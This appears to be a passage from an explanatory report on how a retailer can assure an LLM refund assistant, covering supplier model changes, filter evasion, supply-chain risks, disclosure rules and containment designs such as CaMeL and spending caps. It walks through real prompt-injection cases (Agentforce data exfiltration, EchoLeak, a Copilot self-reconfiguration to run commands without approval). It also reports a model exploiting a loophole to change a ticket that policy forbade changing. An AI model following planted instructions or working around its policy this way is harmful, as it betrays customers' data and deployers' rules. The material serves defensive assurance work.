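Compression cannot add documents to the training data, but a new prompt can make the model more likely to reproduce what it has already memorised. The judge's catch rate may also change when a different model writes the replies. If the judge runs on the changed LLM, the retailer must always measure the judge's error rates again.

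The retailer will usually not know the cause, so it should use the last column unless the supplier gives a credible explanation. It can start by replaying the attacks that came closest to success, because a single forbidden refund would show that the old claim is now false. If they all fail, the retailer still needs to run the full tests, because attacks developed against an old model often work poorly on a new one.

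The retailer can reuse its random sample of emails if customers still write in the same way and nobody has used those emails to adjust the assistant. If engineers rewrote the system prompt until every email in the sample passed, the sample no longer represents unseen mail, and the retailer needs to draw a new one. To support a claim of one failure in a thousand, the assistant must handle 2,995 emails without a failure in each rerun. At 0.86 changes a year, the retailer would need to run about 2,600 emails a year on average and check the replies.

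Customers may receive bad replies after the model changes but before the change is detected. The hourly tracker compares one set of 24 requests with the next, so detection may take about a day. An assistant that answers 100,000 emails a year handles about 274 in that time. If the new model fails on 1% of them, about three customers will have received a bad reply before anyone knows that the earlier test results no longer apply. More will follow unless staff take over refunds until the tests have been rerun.

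A monitor can also miss a change. A supplier might send only long or difficult emails to a cheaper model, and the monitor's test input, the letter "x", would never reach that model. The retailer should therefore also rerun the tests on a fixed schedule, using emails as long and as varied as those its customers send.

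## Incidents and vulnerable components in deployed systems

The retailer's tests can only find failures that its engineers thought to look for. The engineers can learn about others, including failures in the software around the model, from records of what went wrong in other companies' systems.

### What an incident can prove

In 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot, but a tribunal in British Columbia ordered it to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024).

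The case shows that a chatbot can misstate a refund policy and that the deployer may have to pay for the mistake. But it can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because nobody counted the passengers who received correct answers or those who received wrong answers and never complained. The decision also doesn't establish what kind of software the chatbot used.

One confirmed incident refutes a claim that a failure is impossible, but a lack of published incidents proves little about safety. A supplier may have published none because its product is safe, because its customers didn't notice the failures, or because it withheld them for legal reasons.

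### How attackers get past deployed filters

*A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues) examines 1,551 malicious emails that got past all the commercial filters at five companies over ten months. The companies receive over 60 million emails a month, and their filters block 17% of them. The researchers knew about the 1,551 only because employees reported them and analysts confirmed the reports. The filters missed about 15,500 malicious emails if employees report one in ten of those that reach them, or about 155,000 if they report one in a hundred.

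The attackers mostly worked around the filters. They registered websites weeks in advance, because filters treat new sites as suspicious. They put links in QR codes, which employees open on personal phones outside the company's defences. Some sites showed the phishing page only to visitors who didn't look like automated scanners. Commercial filters also check the sender's identity and lists of known bad addresses, so not every miss was a classifier's mistake.

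Evidence about classifiers alone supports the same conclusion. The 100 phishing pages described earlier, which attackers had cropped, masked or blurred, come from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023). *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) reviews cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and describes one real evasion as closer to brute force. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran seven published detectors on up to 451,514 real phishing pages and found that removing or recolouring a logo could be enough to evade detection. These were research models, not deployed filters. One caught 78% of phishing pages but also flagged 93% of legitimate ones, so its detection rate alone would be very misleading.

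An attacker who alters a phishing page to evade a filter, for example by blurring a logo, may also fool fewer people. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) showed phishing pages to 470 people, who knew that the study was about phishing. The participants recognised real phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector more easily than ordinary ones.

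Gradient attacks are nevertheless a practical threat in some systems. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes one on Gmail, which used a model called Magika to identify each attached file's type and send it to a specialised malware scanner. The researchers used gradients to find 13-byte changes that made Magika misidentify a malicious file in 90% of cases, and they showed that such files could get past the whole system. They had Gmail's permission and sent the files only to themselves.

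The attack was practical because Gmail used the same Magika weights that Google had published, so an attacker could have prepared the file on their own computer. Google has since deployed a defended version. A well-resourced attacker needs to change 50 bytes to succeed against it 20% of the time. Magika's only job was to recognise each file's type, which determined the malware scanner used. An assurance case that covered the scanners but not Magika would have missed this weakness.

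The retailer's engineers should therefore test their filter with simple tricks and recently reported spam before spending money on gradient attacks. That order would change if they used a filter with published weights.

### Prompt injection in commercial products

Researchers have also found prompt injection vulnerabilities in products that companies were already using. The case closest to the retailer's assistant involved Agentforce, Salesforce's software for building AI agents that work with customer records. In 2025, researchers at Noma Security put instructions in a public enquiry form for potential customers. When an employee later asked the agent about the enquiry, the agent sent customer data to an outside address. Salesforce's list of trusted addresses included a domain whose registration had expired, and the researchers had bought it for $5. Salesforce secured the domain and began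 enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents.

Aim Security reported a similar vulnerability, called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and documents. An outsider could email hidden instructions to an employee. If Copilot retrieved that email while answering a question, it could add confidential text to a web address. The employee's software would then open the address and send the text to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers and said it had affected no customers.

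Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, found that text planted in a programming project could make GitHub Copilot change its own settings so that it would run commands without the programmer's approval. An attacker could then have taken over the programmer's computer. Microsoft released a fix in August 2025.

All three reports came from researchers, so they show that the attacks were possible but not that criminals used them. The first two vulnerabilities scored above 9 out of 10 for severity, which measures how easy and harmful an attack would be, not how often it occurs.

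Salesforce's fix blocked one route for data to leak, but it did not enable the LLM to distinguish an enquiry from an instruction. A planted instruction might still make an agent misuse the actions it is allowed to take. The retailer should therefore treat a supplier's announcement of a fix as evidence about one route, and rerun its own refund attack tests.

### Ordinary flaws and model flaws

Many vulnerabilities in AI products are ordinary software flaws, which engineers can usually fix by installing a corrected version. A flaw in what the model has learned is harder to fix because nobody can point to a faulty line of code. The standard catalogues do not clearly separate the two kinds of flaw. In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) match ten LLM risks to MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses and find an equivalent for all except misinformation.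 Prompt injection now has its own entry, although no software update reliably removes it.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) uses a more helpful test. It includes a general software weakness only if adding an LLM changes how an attack works or how much harm it does. Most of the component flaws that researchers have counted would fail this test, because they would be the same in a product without an LLM.

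### Model files that can run code

A downloaded model file can run malicious code on a computer before the model processes any input. Some of these files use a Python format called pickle, which can run commands when a program opens the file. The model may otherwise work normally, so an accuracy test would not reveal the problem.

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced 16,977 models that a security scanner had flagged on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They found references to 3,757 of them, or 22.1%, in code on GitHub.

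| Where flagged models appeared | Number |
|---|---|
| Public GitHub repositories | 5,040 |
| Software packages from those repositories | 185 |
| Models that developers had fine-tuned from flagged ones | 419 |
| Web applications on Hugging Face | 1,239 |

These figures measure possible exposure. A program may contain a model's name without ever loading the model, and the flagged model referenced most often is a tiny one that Hugging Face provides for software tests. The scanner's automatic labels can also be wrong. But the search missed private code and programs that build a model's name while running.

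Nguyen and colleagues therefore examined more closely how programs used 289 of the models. Of these, 237 had flaws that could take effect when a program opened the file and 59 had flaws that could take effect while the model ran, so at least seven had both. None had a backdoor of the kind the scanner checks for. This is weak evidence that the models were free of backdoors, because the scanner does not cover poisoned training data.

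The researchers found 533 places where a program opened a flagged file in an unsafe way. In 261, the developer had left out or switched off an available safeguard. The other 272 used loading functions that the researchers classed as having no such safeguard. None of the common coding patterns they identified included a check of where the model came from or whether its file had changed.

Apart from test models, the most referenced flagged model is a sentiment classifier for text. It appears in 449 repositories, and developers have fine-tuned 24 other models from it, only four of which use a safer file format. This risk therefore applies to classifiers as much as to generative models. The retailer avoided the risk by training its own filter, and it never opens a model file when it uses a hosted LLM. If it downloaded an open-weight LLM to examine the weights, it would take on this risk.

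### Known vulnerabilities in software packages

Models also depend on third-party software packages. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the code published with 52 open-source LLMs. That code used 482 packages, in which public databases listed 890 vulnerabilities. Of the 33 repositories with a file specifying which package versions to install, 25 allowed at least one version with a known vulnerability.

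The 890 vulnerabilities cover many versions of each package, so no single LLM had close to that many. Three packages, TensorFlow, Django and Ansible, accounted for 71% of them. TensorFlow is a general machine learning library that developers also use to build classifiers, and Django and Ansible are not AI software. The most common type of flaw lets an attacker crash or overload a program. Even if a file allows a vulnerable version, the version installed may be a safe one.

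The vulnerabilities existed for a median of 56.2 months before anyone disclosed them, compared with 39 months for Python packages in general. A clean scan therefore shows only that a package has no reported vulnerabilities.

These results also show that statistical testing conflicts with the need for security updates. Testing requires the retailer to keep the system it tested, which means pinning every package to an exact version. But 19.8% of the versions that developers had pinned contained known vulnerabilities. The retailer therefore has to install security updates and then rerun at least some tests. It cannot do this for its LLM supplier's packages.

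### Package names that models invent

Code-writing models sometimes generate instructions to install a package that doesn't exist, which creates a supply chain risk that classifiers don't pose. An attacker who notices the invented name can register it and upload malicious software, and the next programmer who follows the same instructions will install it.

Joseph Spracklen and others measured how often models write code that names nonexistent packages in *We Have a Package for You!* (2025). They had 16 models write 576,000 code samples, which named packages 2.23 million times. In 19.7% of cases, the package did not exist. The average was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. These models are now old, and current ones may do better.

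An invented name is useful to an attacker only if models repeat it. When the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced invented names and ran each ten more times, 43% of the names reappeared every time. An attacker could therefore find good candidates by asking a popular model common programming questions.

In 2024 Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, registered one such name and uploaded an empty package under it. People and programs downloaded the package more than 30,000 times in three months, and he found that the installation instructions for a project by the Chinese company Alibaba recommended it. The download count may overstate the number of potential victims, because one organisation can download a package many times.

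If the retailer's engineers use a code-writing model, this risk can affect the refund program and the spam filter as well as the assistant. The engineers need to check each new package name against a list of reviewed packages, because checking only that a package exists would not catch the attacker's package.

### When a supplier changes the instructions

A supplier can greatly change how a live system behaves without replacing the model. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation. It promised closer review of such changes and began to publish its system prompts.

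In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages, including praise for Hitler. xAI said that a software update had brought back old instructions for 16 hours, and that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. Outsiders could not check either claim against xAI's internal records.

If xAI's account is right, a checksum of the model's weights would have been the same before, during and after the July incident. The hourly tracker described earlier needs about a day to detect a change, so it might have raised an alarm only after the instructions had been removed. Both incidents affected the chatbot on X, and companies renting the model may not have received the same instructions. But a retailer whose supplier made such a mistake would probably learn of it from customers.

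### Test environments as suppliers

Tests can also cause incidents. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. A contractor had run some of the tests. A test environment is therefore another third-party dependency that the retailer has to check before relying on it. If the retailer hires a company to attack its assistant, it should first confirm that the dummy refund program can't reach the real payment system.

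## What suppliers disclose and what buyers report

The retailer can't use tests to find out where its LLM's training data came from or which faults the supplier already knows about, so it has to rely on the supplier's documents. These documents are evidence of what the supplier claimed, and sometimes of what it tested, but they don't show how the model will treat the retailer's customers. Interviews with buyers are similarly limited, because they show what practitioners lack but not how well their systems work.

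### Reading a system card for the refund assistant

Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 is more than a hundred pages long. It names the broad sources of the training data, such as public web pages, private data from other companies, paid contractors' work and text written by models. It does not list the datasets, so a buyer can't check them for planted documents.

One of its examples is directly relevant to refunds. In a simulated test of airline customer service, the policy forbade changes to the cheapest tickets, and the test's designers expected the model to refuse them. Instead, the model upgraded the ticket and then changed it, because the policy allowed passengers to upgrade those tickets and to change them once upgraded. A retailer therefore has good reason to check whether its own assistant would reclassify an opened kettle as faulty to help a customer.

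The retailer's assurance case needs more than such examples:

| What the case needs | What suppliers' documents usually offer | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Broad categories of source | The datasets, and any search of them for poisoning |
| Version | A model name and release date | Proof that the supplier is serving that version |
| Test conditions | For some tests, the number of attempts and whether safeguards were on | Results with the retailer's prompt, documents and refund command |
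| Known failures | Selected examples and rates | A full list, including faults that other customers reported |
| Notice of changes | Dates for retiring old models | Notice of compression, hidden prompts and new filters |

The information in the last row usually comes from the supplier's developer documentation, not the card. In 2025, Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. That promise did not cover faults such as the infrastructure bugs that affected Claude that year without a change in the model's name.

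Even complete test results would describe only the model, not the assistant built on it. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* warns that a model with strong benchmark scores may still fail once connected to a company's own data, retrieval software and safeguards.

### How much suppliers publish

Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton score AI developers on 100 indicators of transparency. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition, reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. Companies disclosed least about the data and computing power they used for training.

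The fall in the average score overstates how much companies changed. The researchers made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without those four, the 2025 average would be about 49, which removes roughly half of the fall. The 2024 average also includes companies that the 2025 edition left out. But some of the decline is probably real. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a transparency report, down from 74% a year earlier.

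The scores also show that access to a model's weights is a poor substitute for disclosure. Developers of open-weight models scored higher on average, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta were all in the bottom half. Amazon, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and others earned no points for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. IBM scored 95, the highest in any year.

A high score means that a company published a lot, even if strangers can easily hijack its model. The retailer can use the index to predict which suppliers will answer its questions, but it needs attack tests to compare how well their models resist hijacking.

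### What national security buyers lacked

Government agencies have more bargaining power than a retailer, so their difficulties are informative. For *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, Powell and Oswald (2024) of CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, interviewed 28 people from government, industry and universities between June and September 2023. They also held a workshop with 11 industry representatives.

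Powell and Oswald's interviewees complained that suppliers mixed claims with evidence. One said that people could "just write down an opinion" on a model card, a short standard form that describes a model. System cards cover more of the product, but Powell and Oswald found that they were too loosely structured at the time. Readers could easily find the evidence in a card convincing without noticing what the supplier had left out. One government interviewee called the origin of training data the "biggest issue" with third-party AI, and said copyright worries kept suppliers from being open about it.

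Powell and Oswald proposed a system card with fixed headings, which makes a missing answer visible. Its six parts are a summary, the system's purpose and legal basis, the supply chain, performance and security, ethics, and plans for monitoring and updates. Supplier and buyer fill it in together, and different people assess the evidence. The supply chain part records who carried out each stage of development and where the data, hardware, computing power and models came from. If the supplier won't answer, the buyer has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

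They also recommended putting some of these demands in the contract. The buyer could require a right to audit the system, reports of faults, and a saved copy of the system whenever it causes harm. The saved copy would be especially useful to a retailer, because without it the retailer might be unable to reproduce a forbidden refund after the supplier updated the model.

Powell and Oswald illustrated the template only with hypothetical cases, so there is no evidence yet that it helps reviewers catch bad systems. It could also create false confidence if reviewers lack the skill to judge what suppliers enter. Powell and Oswald acknowledge false confidence as a risk of assurance in general.

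Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) drew on 15 interviews from August to October 2025 for *Growing the UK’s AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*. They found that procurement staff may not know what evidence they can ask for, and that some organisations assume anything they have bought has already been assured. Several interviewees complained that vendors were assessing their own products. Another said some people in defence saw assurance as "standing still and thinking about the problem".

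Hiring an outside tester doesn't fully solve this. Karner and colleagues report that testers often lack access to training data and to details of how the buyer will use the system. Buyers struggle to tell good testers from bad ones because there is no established certification. Some interviewees sell assurance and stand to gain if the market grows, but government buyers also complained about the lack of certification. Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common any of these problems is.

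### What outside testers could do

In early 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit owned by a government agency, matched 17 organisations that had generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. Its *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) states that nine of the applications were in full use, seven were in beta or limited release, and one was still in testing. Five of the 17 served customers or the public. Only three used an LLM to direct an agent, so the pilot offers limited experience with systems like the refund assistant.

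The organisers deliberately did not ask for the test results. The pilot therefore shows what testing required, but not how many applications failed.

Finding suitable test data was the most common difficulty, reported for 13 of the 17 applications. Five had trouble with access to the application or its speed, five with confidentiality, and three with getting repeatable results. Many tests took the tester and the deployer a combined 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks. Most testers used only a few hundred test cases, too few to support a claim that the failure rate is below one in a thousand.

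The report itself contains an error about sample size. In a guest article, a founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI writes that catching a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts. The zero-failure bound gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.0001}{\ln 0.9999} \approx 92{,}000$$

With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing even one such failure is only about 63%. A buyer should ask testers to show their arithmetic.

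The pilot's most useful lesson for the retailer comes from Changi General Hospital, whose application read medical reports and recommended when each patient should return for a check-up. The testers judged the final recommendation and also compared the facts that the LLM had extracted with an expert's list. They then ran those facts through the fixed rules of the medical guideline and compared the outcome. If the retailer's assistant wrongly approves a refund, the retailer can use the same method to find out whether the assistant misread the email or misapplied the policy. Ordinary code can do much of this checking, which reduces the need for a judge model.

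Testers also found that a metric's name could leave an important choice of definition unclear. "Faithfulness" can mean that the source documents support a statement or merely that they do not contradict it. If the assistant promises a refund within three days and the retailer's documents give no time limit, the promise is faithful only in the second sense.

Singapore has continued the work in a permanent programme, which began in July 2025 according to the OECD's page on the *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). Such programmes examine the application that the deployer controls, which leaves access to the supplier's model as a separate problem.

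### Component lists and signatures

Buyers can check some claims about origin without trusting anyone's description of how a model behaves. A software bill of materials lists a product's components and their versions, and similar lists for AI can include models and datasets. When researchers announce a flaw in a package, a retailer with such a list can quickly see whether it uses the affected version. The retailer can't use the list to find flaws that nobody has reported, and it relies on whoever compiled the list to have included every component.

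Cryptographic signing shows whether a file has changed since its publisher signed it. For a model, it works as follows:

1. The publisher computes a checksum for every file in the model and puts the checksums in a list.
2. The publisher signs the list with a secret key.
3. The user recomputes the checksums and verifies the signature with the matching public key.

If everything matches, the files are the ones that the key's holder signed. This would provide the check for altered files that Nguyen and colleagues found missing from public code. But a model that learned a backdoor during training still passes, because the publisher signs it with the backdoor inside. A pickle file containing malicious commands also passes if the publisher put them there or failed to notice them.

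Malicious software can also carry a valid signature if an attacker gets into the publisher's own systems. In 2020, investigators discovered that attackers had inserted malicious code into SolarWinds' network-management software while the company was building it. SolarWinds signed the software as usual, and up to 18,000 customers installed it.

A retailer can check signatures on an open-weight LLM and on the packages around the assistant. For a hosted LLM, it would need the kind of signed hardware record described earlier. Neither method indicates whether the LLM will pay a forbidden refund.

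### What suppliers must disclose

The European Union's AI Act places a disclosure duty directly on companies that provide general-purpose models. Article 53 requires them to give documentation to businesses that build the models into their own AI systems, and to keep it up to date. The documentation must enable those businesses to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. At a minimum it covers:

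- the tasks the model is meant for and its acceptable uses
- its release date, architecture and number of parameters
- the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
- what the business needs in order to integrate it
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the provider selected it

Providers must also publish a summary of their training content. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them from August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

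A retailer that offers its assistant in the EU would normally count as one of these businesses, although the Act calls it a "provider" of an AI system and uses "deployer" for an organisation that uses one. The documentation would help with the first two rows of the table above, but less with the others, because the minimum list does not include attack success rates and the Act sets no notice period for model changes. Suppliers may also protect trade secrets. Providers of the most powerful models must test for serious risks and report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to each customer. Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they pose such risks.

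Companies that sign the transparency chapter of the voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, agree to answer reasonable requests for further information from such businesses within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances.

British guidance comes closer to addressing what the retailer lacks, but suppliers don't have to follow it. Under the government's code of practice for AI cyber security (2025), developers should publish checksums for the model components they release and help operators evaluate model changes, for example by offering early access and separate versions. The UK government's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* notes that a global standard now builds on this code, and that buyers can use a companion code for software to set requirements for their suppliers.

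NIST's voluntary profile for generative AI (2024) places more of the work on buyers. It suggests that they write quality and security requirements into their contracts and prepare for a supplier's failure. This advice is sensible if the supplier is willing to negotiate.

### Secrecy and outside access

Suppliers have different reasons for withholding different kinds of information. Competitors could learn a lot from a detailed account of how a company selected its training data, and the weights would give them the whole model. They would learn much less from a list of known failures or a log of changes, which the retailer needs most. Fear of copyright claims explains why a supplier hides its data sources, but it gives a buyer no reason to trust those sources.

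Security is a better reason to keep filters and hidden prompts secret, though a limited one. In experiments by Nasr and colleagues, keeping the MELON defence secret made attacks on it somewhat less successful, but most still worked.

An outside examiner could inspect confidential material without publishing it. Powell and Oswald suggest audits in which suppliers show auditors their intellectual property in a protected setting. Stephen Casper and others argued that auditors need to do more than query a model, and similarly proposed giving them secure access to its weights. Governments have already done some similar testing. In 2024, Anthropic voluntarily let the British and American AI safety institutes test an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and the institutes published their findings.

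Suppliers' terms of use may also forbid the attacks that independent researchers want to try. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and others asked companies to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety work. Such a promise would protect researchers who test a model by querying it, but it would not give them the model's weights or training data.

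Shared inspections make the most sense for small buyers. A small retailer can't demand a private audit from a company many times its size, but one examiner's report could serve thousands of customers. The report would have to state the exact version examined, what the examiner saw and who paid for the inspection. It would also go out of date, because at the rate Chauvin and colleagues measured, a hosted model will probably change between annual inspections.

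## Limiting what a failing model can do

Whatever the retailer learns about its hosted LLM, it still has to plan for failures. The retailer has the most control over what happens after the LLM fails, because its own software determines how the LLM's output is used.

### Where to look for assurance

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish between trustworthiness and dependability perspectives on assurance. A trustworthiness case relies partly on the model behaving well, whereas a dependability case relies on this little or not at all, so it has to rest on simpler components around the model. These are the two ends of a spectrum, and a real case can draw on both.

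Suppose the assistant's LLM writes a forbidden refund command for one email in 200. A trustworthiness argument would be that better training has cut the rate to one in 10,000. A dependability argument would be that the program with access to the money will not carry out forbidden commands, even if the LLM writes one for every email.

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the dependability methods closely resemble older ones for "software of uncertain pedigree", meaning bought-in components whose quality the buyer can't establish. Car makers, for example, use some software that wasn't developed to the industry's safety standard. Engineers can confine such a component so that its failures don't spread, and check its output before anything acts on it.

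The comparison works well for the refund command, since a payment program can apply the same checks whether the command comes from an LLM or an old accounting package. It works less well for predicting failures. Unlike a hosted LLM, a purchased package usually has a specification, stays the same until the buyer replaces it, and doesn't follow instructions in the data it processes. The retailer can therefore use the old methods of confinement, but it can't assume that a good record elsewhere is strong evidence of how the LLM will behave in its shop.

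### Can prompt injection be eliminated?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has published a view close to the dependability end of the spectrum. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), a technical director at the NCSC, argues that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, unlike SQL injection, a similar attack on databases. He compares an LLM to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using authority the outsider lacks. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls LLMs "inherently confusable" because they enforce no boundary between instructions and data.

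This is an expert's cautiously worded judgement about how LLMs work now, not a proof, but the failure of many prompt-level defences under adaptive attack supports it. He advises relying on safeguards that contain no LLM, distrusting products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and considering not using an LLM at all where the remaining risk is intolerable.

### Six ways to contain the LLM

The simplest protection is to restrict the LLM's permissions, which supports the claim that certain actions are impossible, assuming no other route leads to them. David C recommends imagining the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools. He also endorses the rule that an LLM reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges. For example, a customer may ask for a refund but can't issue one, so an assistant that reads customers' emails should only be able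 to file a refund request.

Another method is to have the LLM produce output that ordinary code can check, regardless of how the LLM arrived at it. This supports the claim that no command that breaks a written rule takes effect, assuming that the rule describes the harm and the code has the true facts. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined 126 rules for three agents and judged that software could enforce 93 of them (74%), mostly by checking the details of a command. For the customer-service agents, they judged that software could enforce 42 of 51 rules.

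Hong and colleagues also show that, without such checks, an airline agent could cancel a flight the passenger had already taken, because the test's designers had put the rule against this only in the prompt. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs that broke a rule from 52% to 20%. Code eliminated violations of the rules it could enforce, and the agents completed as many tasks as before or more, perhaps because a rejected command shows an agent what to correct. However, the 74% is a share of rules, and the rules that code can't enforce may cover the worst harms. A language model wrote the rules for one of the three agents.

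A runtime monitor watches the system while it operates and intervenes when it approaches a limit. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a drone flown by AI. A conventional navigation system detects when the drone is about to leave its permitted airspace, and a conventional guidance system takes over. The claim that the drone stays inside assumes that the monitor can measure the danger and that a safe response exists. A refund program can respond safely by stopping payments, but a car has no equally safe option. Bloomfield and Rushby note that emergency braking may cause a rear-end collision. Monitors can also give early warning. An attacker usually has to refine an attack, so a run of rejected refund commands may reveal it before it succeeds.

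Diverse backups are systems built in different ways, so that one may catch what another misses. The claim that they seldom fail together is hard to support. Suppose two judge models each miss 10% of harmful replies. If their errors are independent, both will miss only 1%. But if 8% of harmful replies are so subtle that both judges miss them, adding the second judge only reduces the share that gets through from 10% to about 8%. Bloomfield and Rushby say there is no feasible way to establish independence, and they use diversity to support a more modest claim. In a nuclear power station, a limitation system tries to bring the plant back within safe limits before the emergency shutdown system has to act. Engineers rely on it only to make disruptive shutdowns rarer, not for safety.

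Human review supports the claim that someone will catch errors that no rule describes, provided that reviewers pay attention and can see evidence that did not come from the assistant.

Finally, the retailer can narrow the conditions of use. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running a driverless shuttle bus on its own track, where it doesn't need to recognise pedestrians. The claim is that evidence from a limited set of conditions covers everything the system will meet, which assumes that something reliably detects when the system is outside them. The assistant might handle only website orders from logged-in customers, which ordinary code can check, and pass everything else to staff.

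### Separating the plan from the email

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and others described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), combines several of these methods. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

1. A privileged LLM reads only the user's request, which CaMeL trusts, and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools.
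3. When the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, a quarantined LLM with no tools reads the text and returns a value in a fixed format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in code inspects the tags and allows or blocks the call.

If a web page contains the instruction "send the files to this address", the quarantined LLM may follow it, but it can only return a value, not add a step to the plan. The planted address might still end up in an existing step, which is why CaMeL needs the tags. In a banking test, for instance, the policy allows a password change only if the new password came from the user. The guarantee depends on a correct interpreter, correct policies and a trustworthy request, but not on either LLM resisting the attack.

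This protection makes the agent less useful. Debenedetti and others reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office work, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) calls the performance comparable, but the loss varies with the task. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on Claude Haiku 4.5 without any attacks, it completed 49 of 97 tasks. They did not test an undefended agent, and many of the failures came from poor plans. But both CaMeL and their extension of it blocked 17 of these harmless tasks, including six of the 16 banking tasks. Neither blocked any of the 20 travel tasks. An honest user may want to write to an address found in a message, and the policy can't distinguish that from an attack.

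Later work has also criticised what the policies can express. CaMeL checks one tool call at a time, so it has no natural way to require that every complaint the agent opens is eventually resolved or passed to staff. CaMeLoT checks every path through the plan before any tool runs. It caught all seven unsafe plans in one test, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues chose the test's rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result does not measure how often this limitation matters. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects to the use of Python because its flexible handling of types and errors makes it hard to guarantee where information flows.

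The main difficulty for the retailer is that CaMeL trusts its user, who in this case is the customer and may be the attacker. The retailer's engineers would therefore have to write the plan themselves, which is feasible for refunds because the steps are always the same. A quarantined LLM would read the email and fill in a form with the order number and a reason from a fixed list, and ordinary code would do the rest. An injected instruction could then change only the contents of the form. It could still change the reason from "opened" to "faulty", but the customer could do that by lying.

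### An assurance case for the refund assistant

Suppose the retailer wants to claim that the assistant can never cause it to pay out more than £500 a day. A cap on each refund is not enough. With a cap of £80 and 100,000 emails a year, the possible loss is £8 million. The refund program therefore also keeps a running total, and it pays an amount $a$ only if

$$0 < a \le P - R \qquad \text{and} \qquad T + a \le L$$

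Here $P$ is the price the customer paid, $R$ is what the retailer has already refunded on that order, $T$ is the total refunded since midnight and $L$ is the daily limit of £500. The total starts at zero, and no payment can take it above $L$, whatever the LLM writes. Without the condition $0 < a$, a refund of minus £400 would lower the total and make room for more payments. The program must also finish one command before it starts the next. If the total is £450 and the program checks two £50 refunds at the same moment, both pass and the total rises to £550.

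The top claim then needs four subclaims:

| Subclaim | Evidence | Doubt to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The program enforces the limit | Proof or line-by-line review, with tests of negative and simultaneous refunds | Can someone take £500 just before midnight and £500 just after? |
| The assistant can pay out money only through this program | A list of all its tools and passwords | Can it also issue vouchers? |
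| The assistant cannot change prices, totals or the limit | Access settings, and failed attempts to change them from its account | Does another tool use an account with wider access? |
| The reviewed program is the one in service | Matching checksums | Who can install a new version? |

None of this evidence is about the LLM, so it remains valid even if the supplier replaces the model or an attacker controls every word of its output. If the retailer can answer the four doubts, it has strong support for the claim.

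Even if the claim holds, the retailer could pay £500 in forbidden refunds every day, or £182,500 a year if nobody notices. The program could enforce the rule about unopened goods by waiting to pay a refund until warehouse staff have recorded the returned item as unopened. The claim also covers only payments, so the assistant might still write a letter promising £5,000. The Air Canada case shows that a company may have to honour what its chatbot says. Hong and colleagues suggest fixed response templates for such messages, so that the program, not the LLM, tells the customer how much the retailer will pay.

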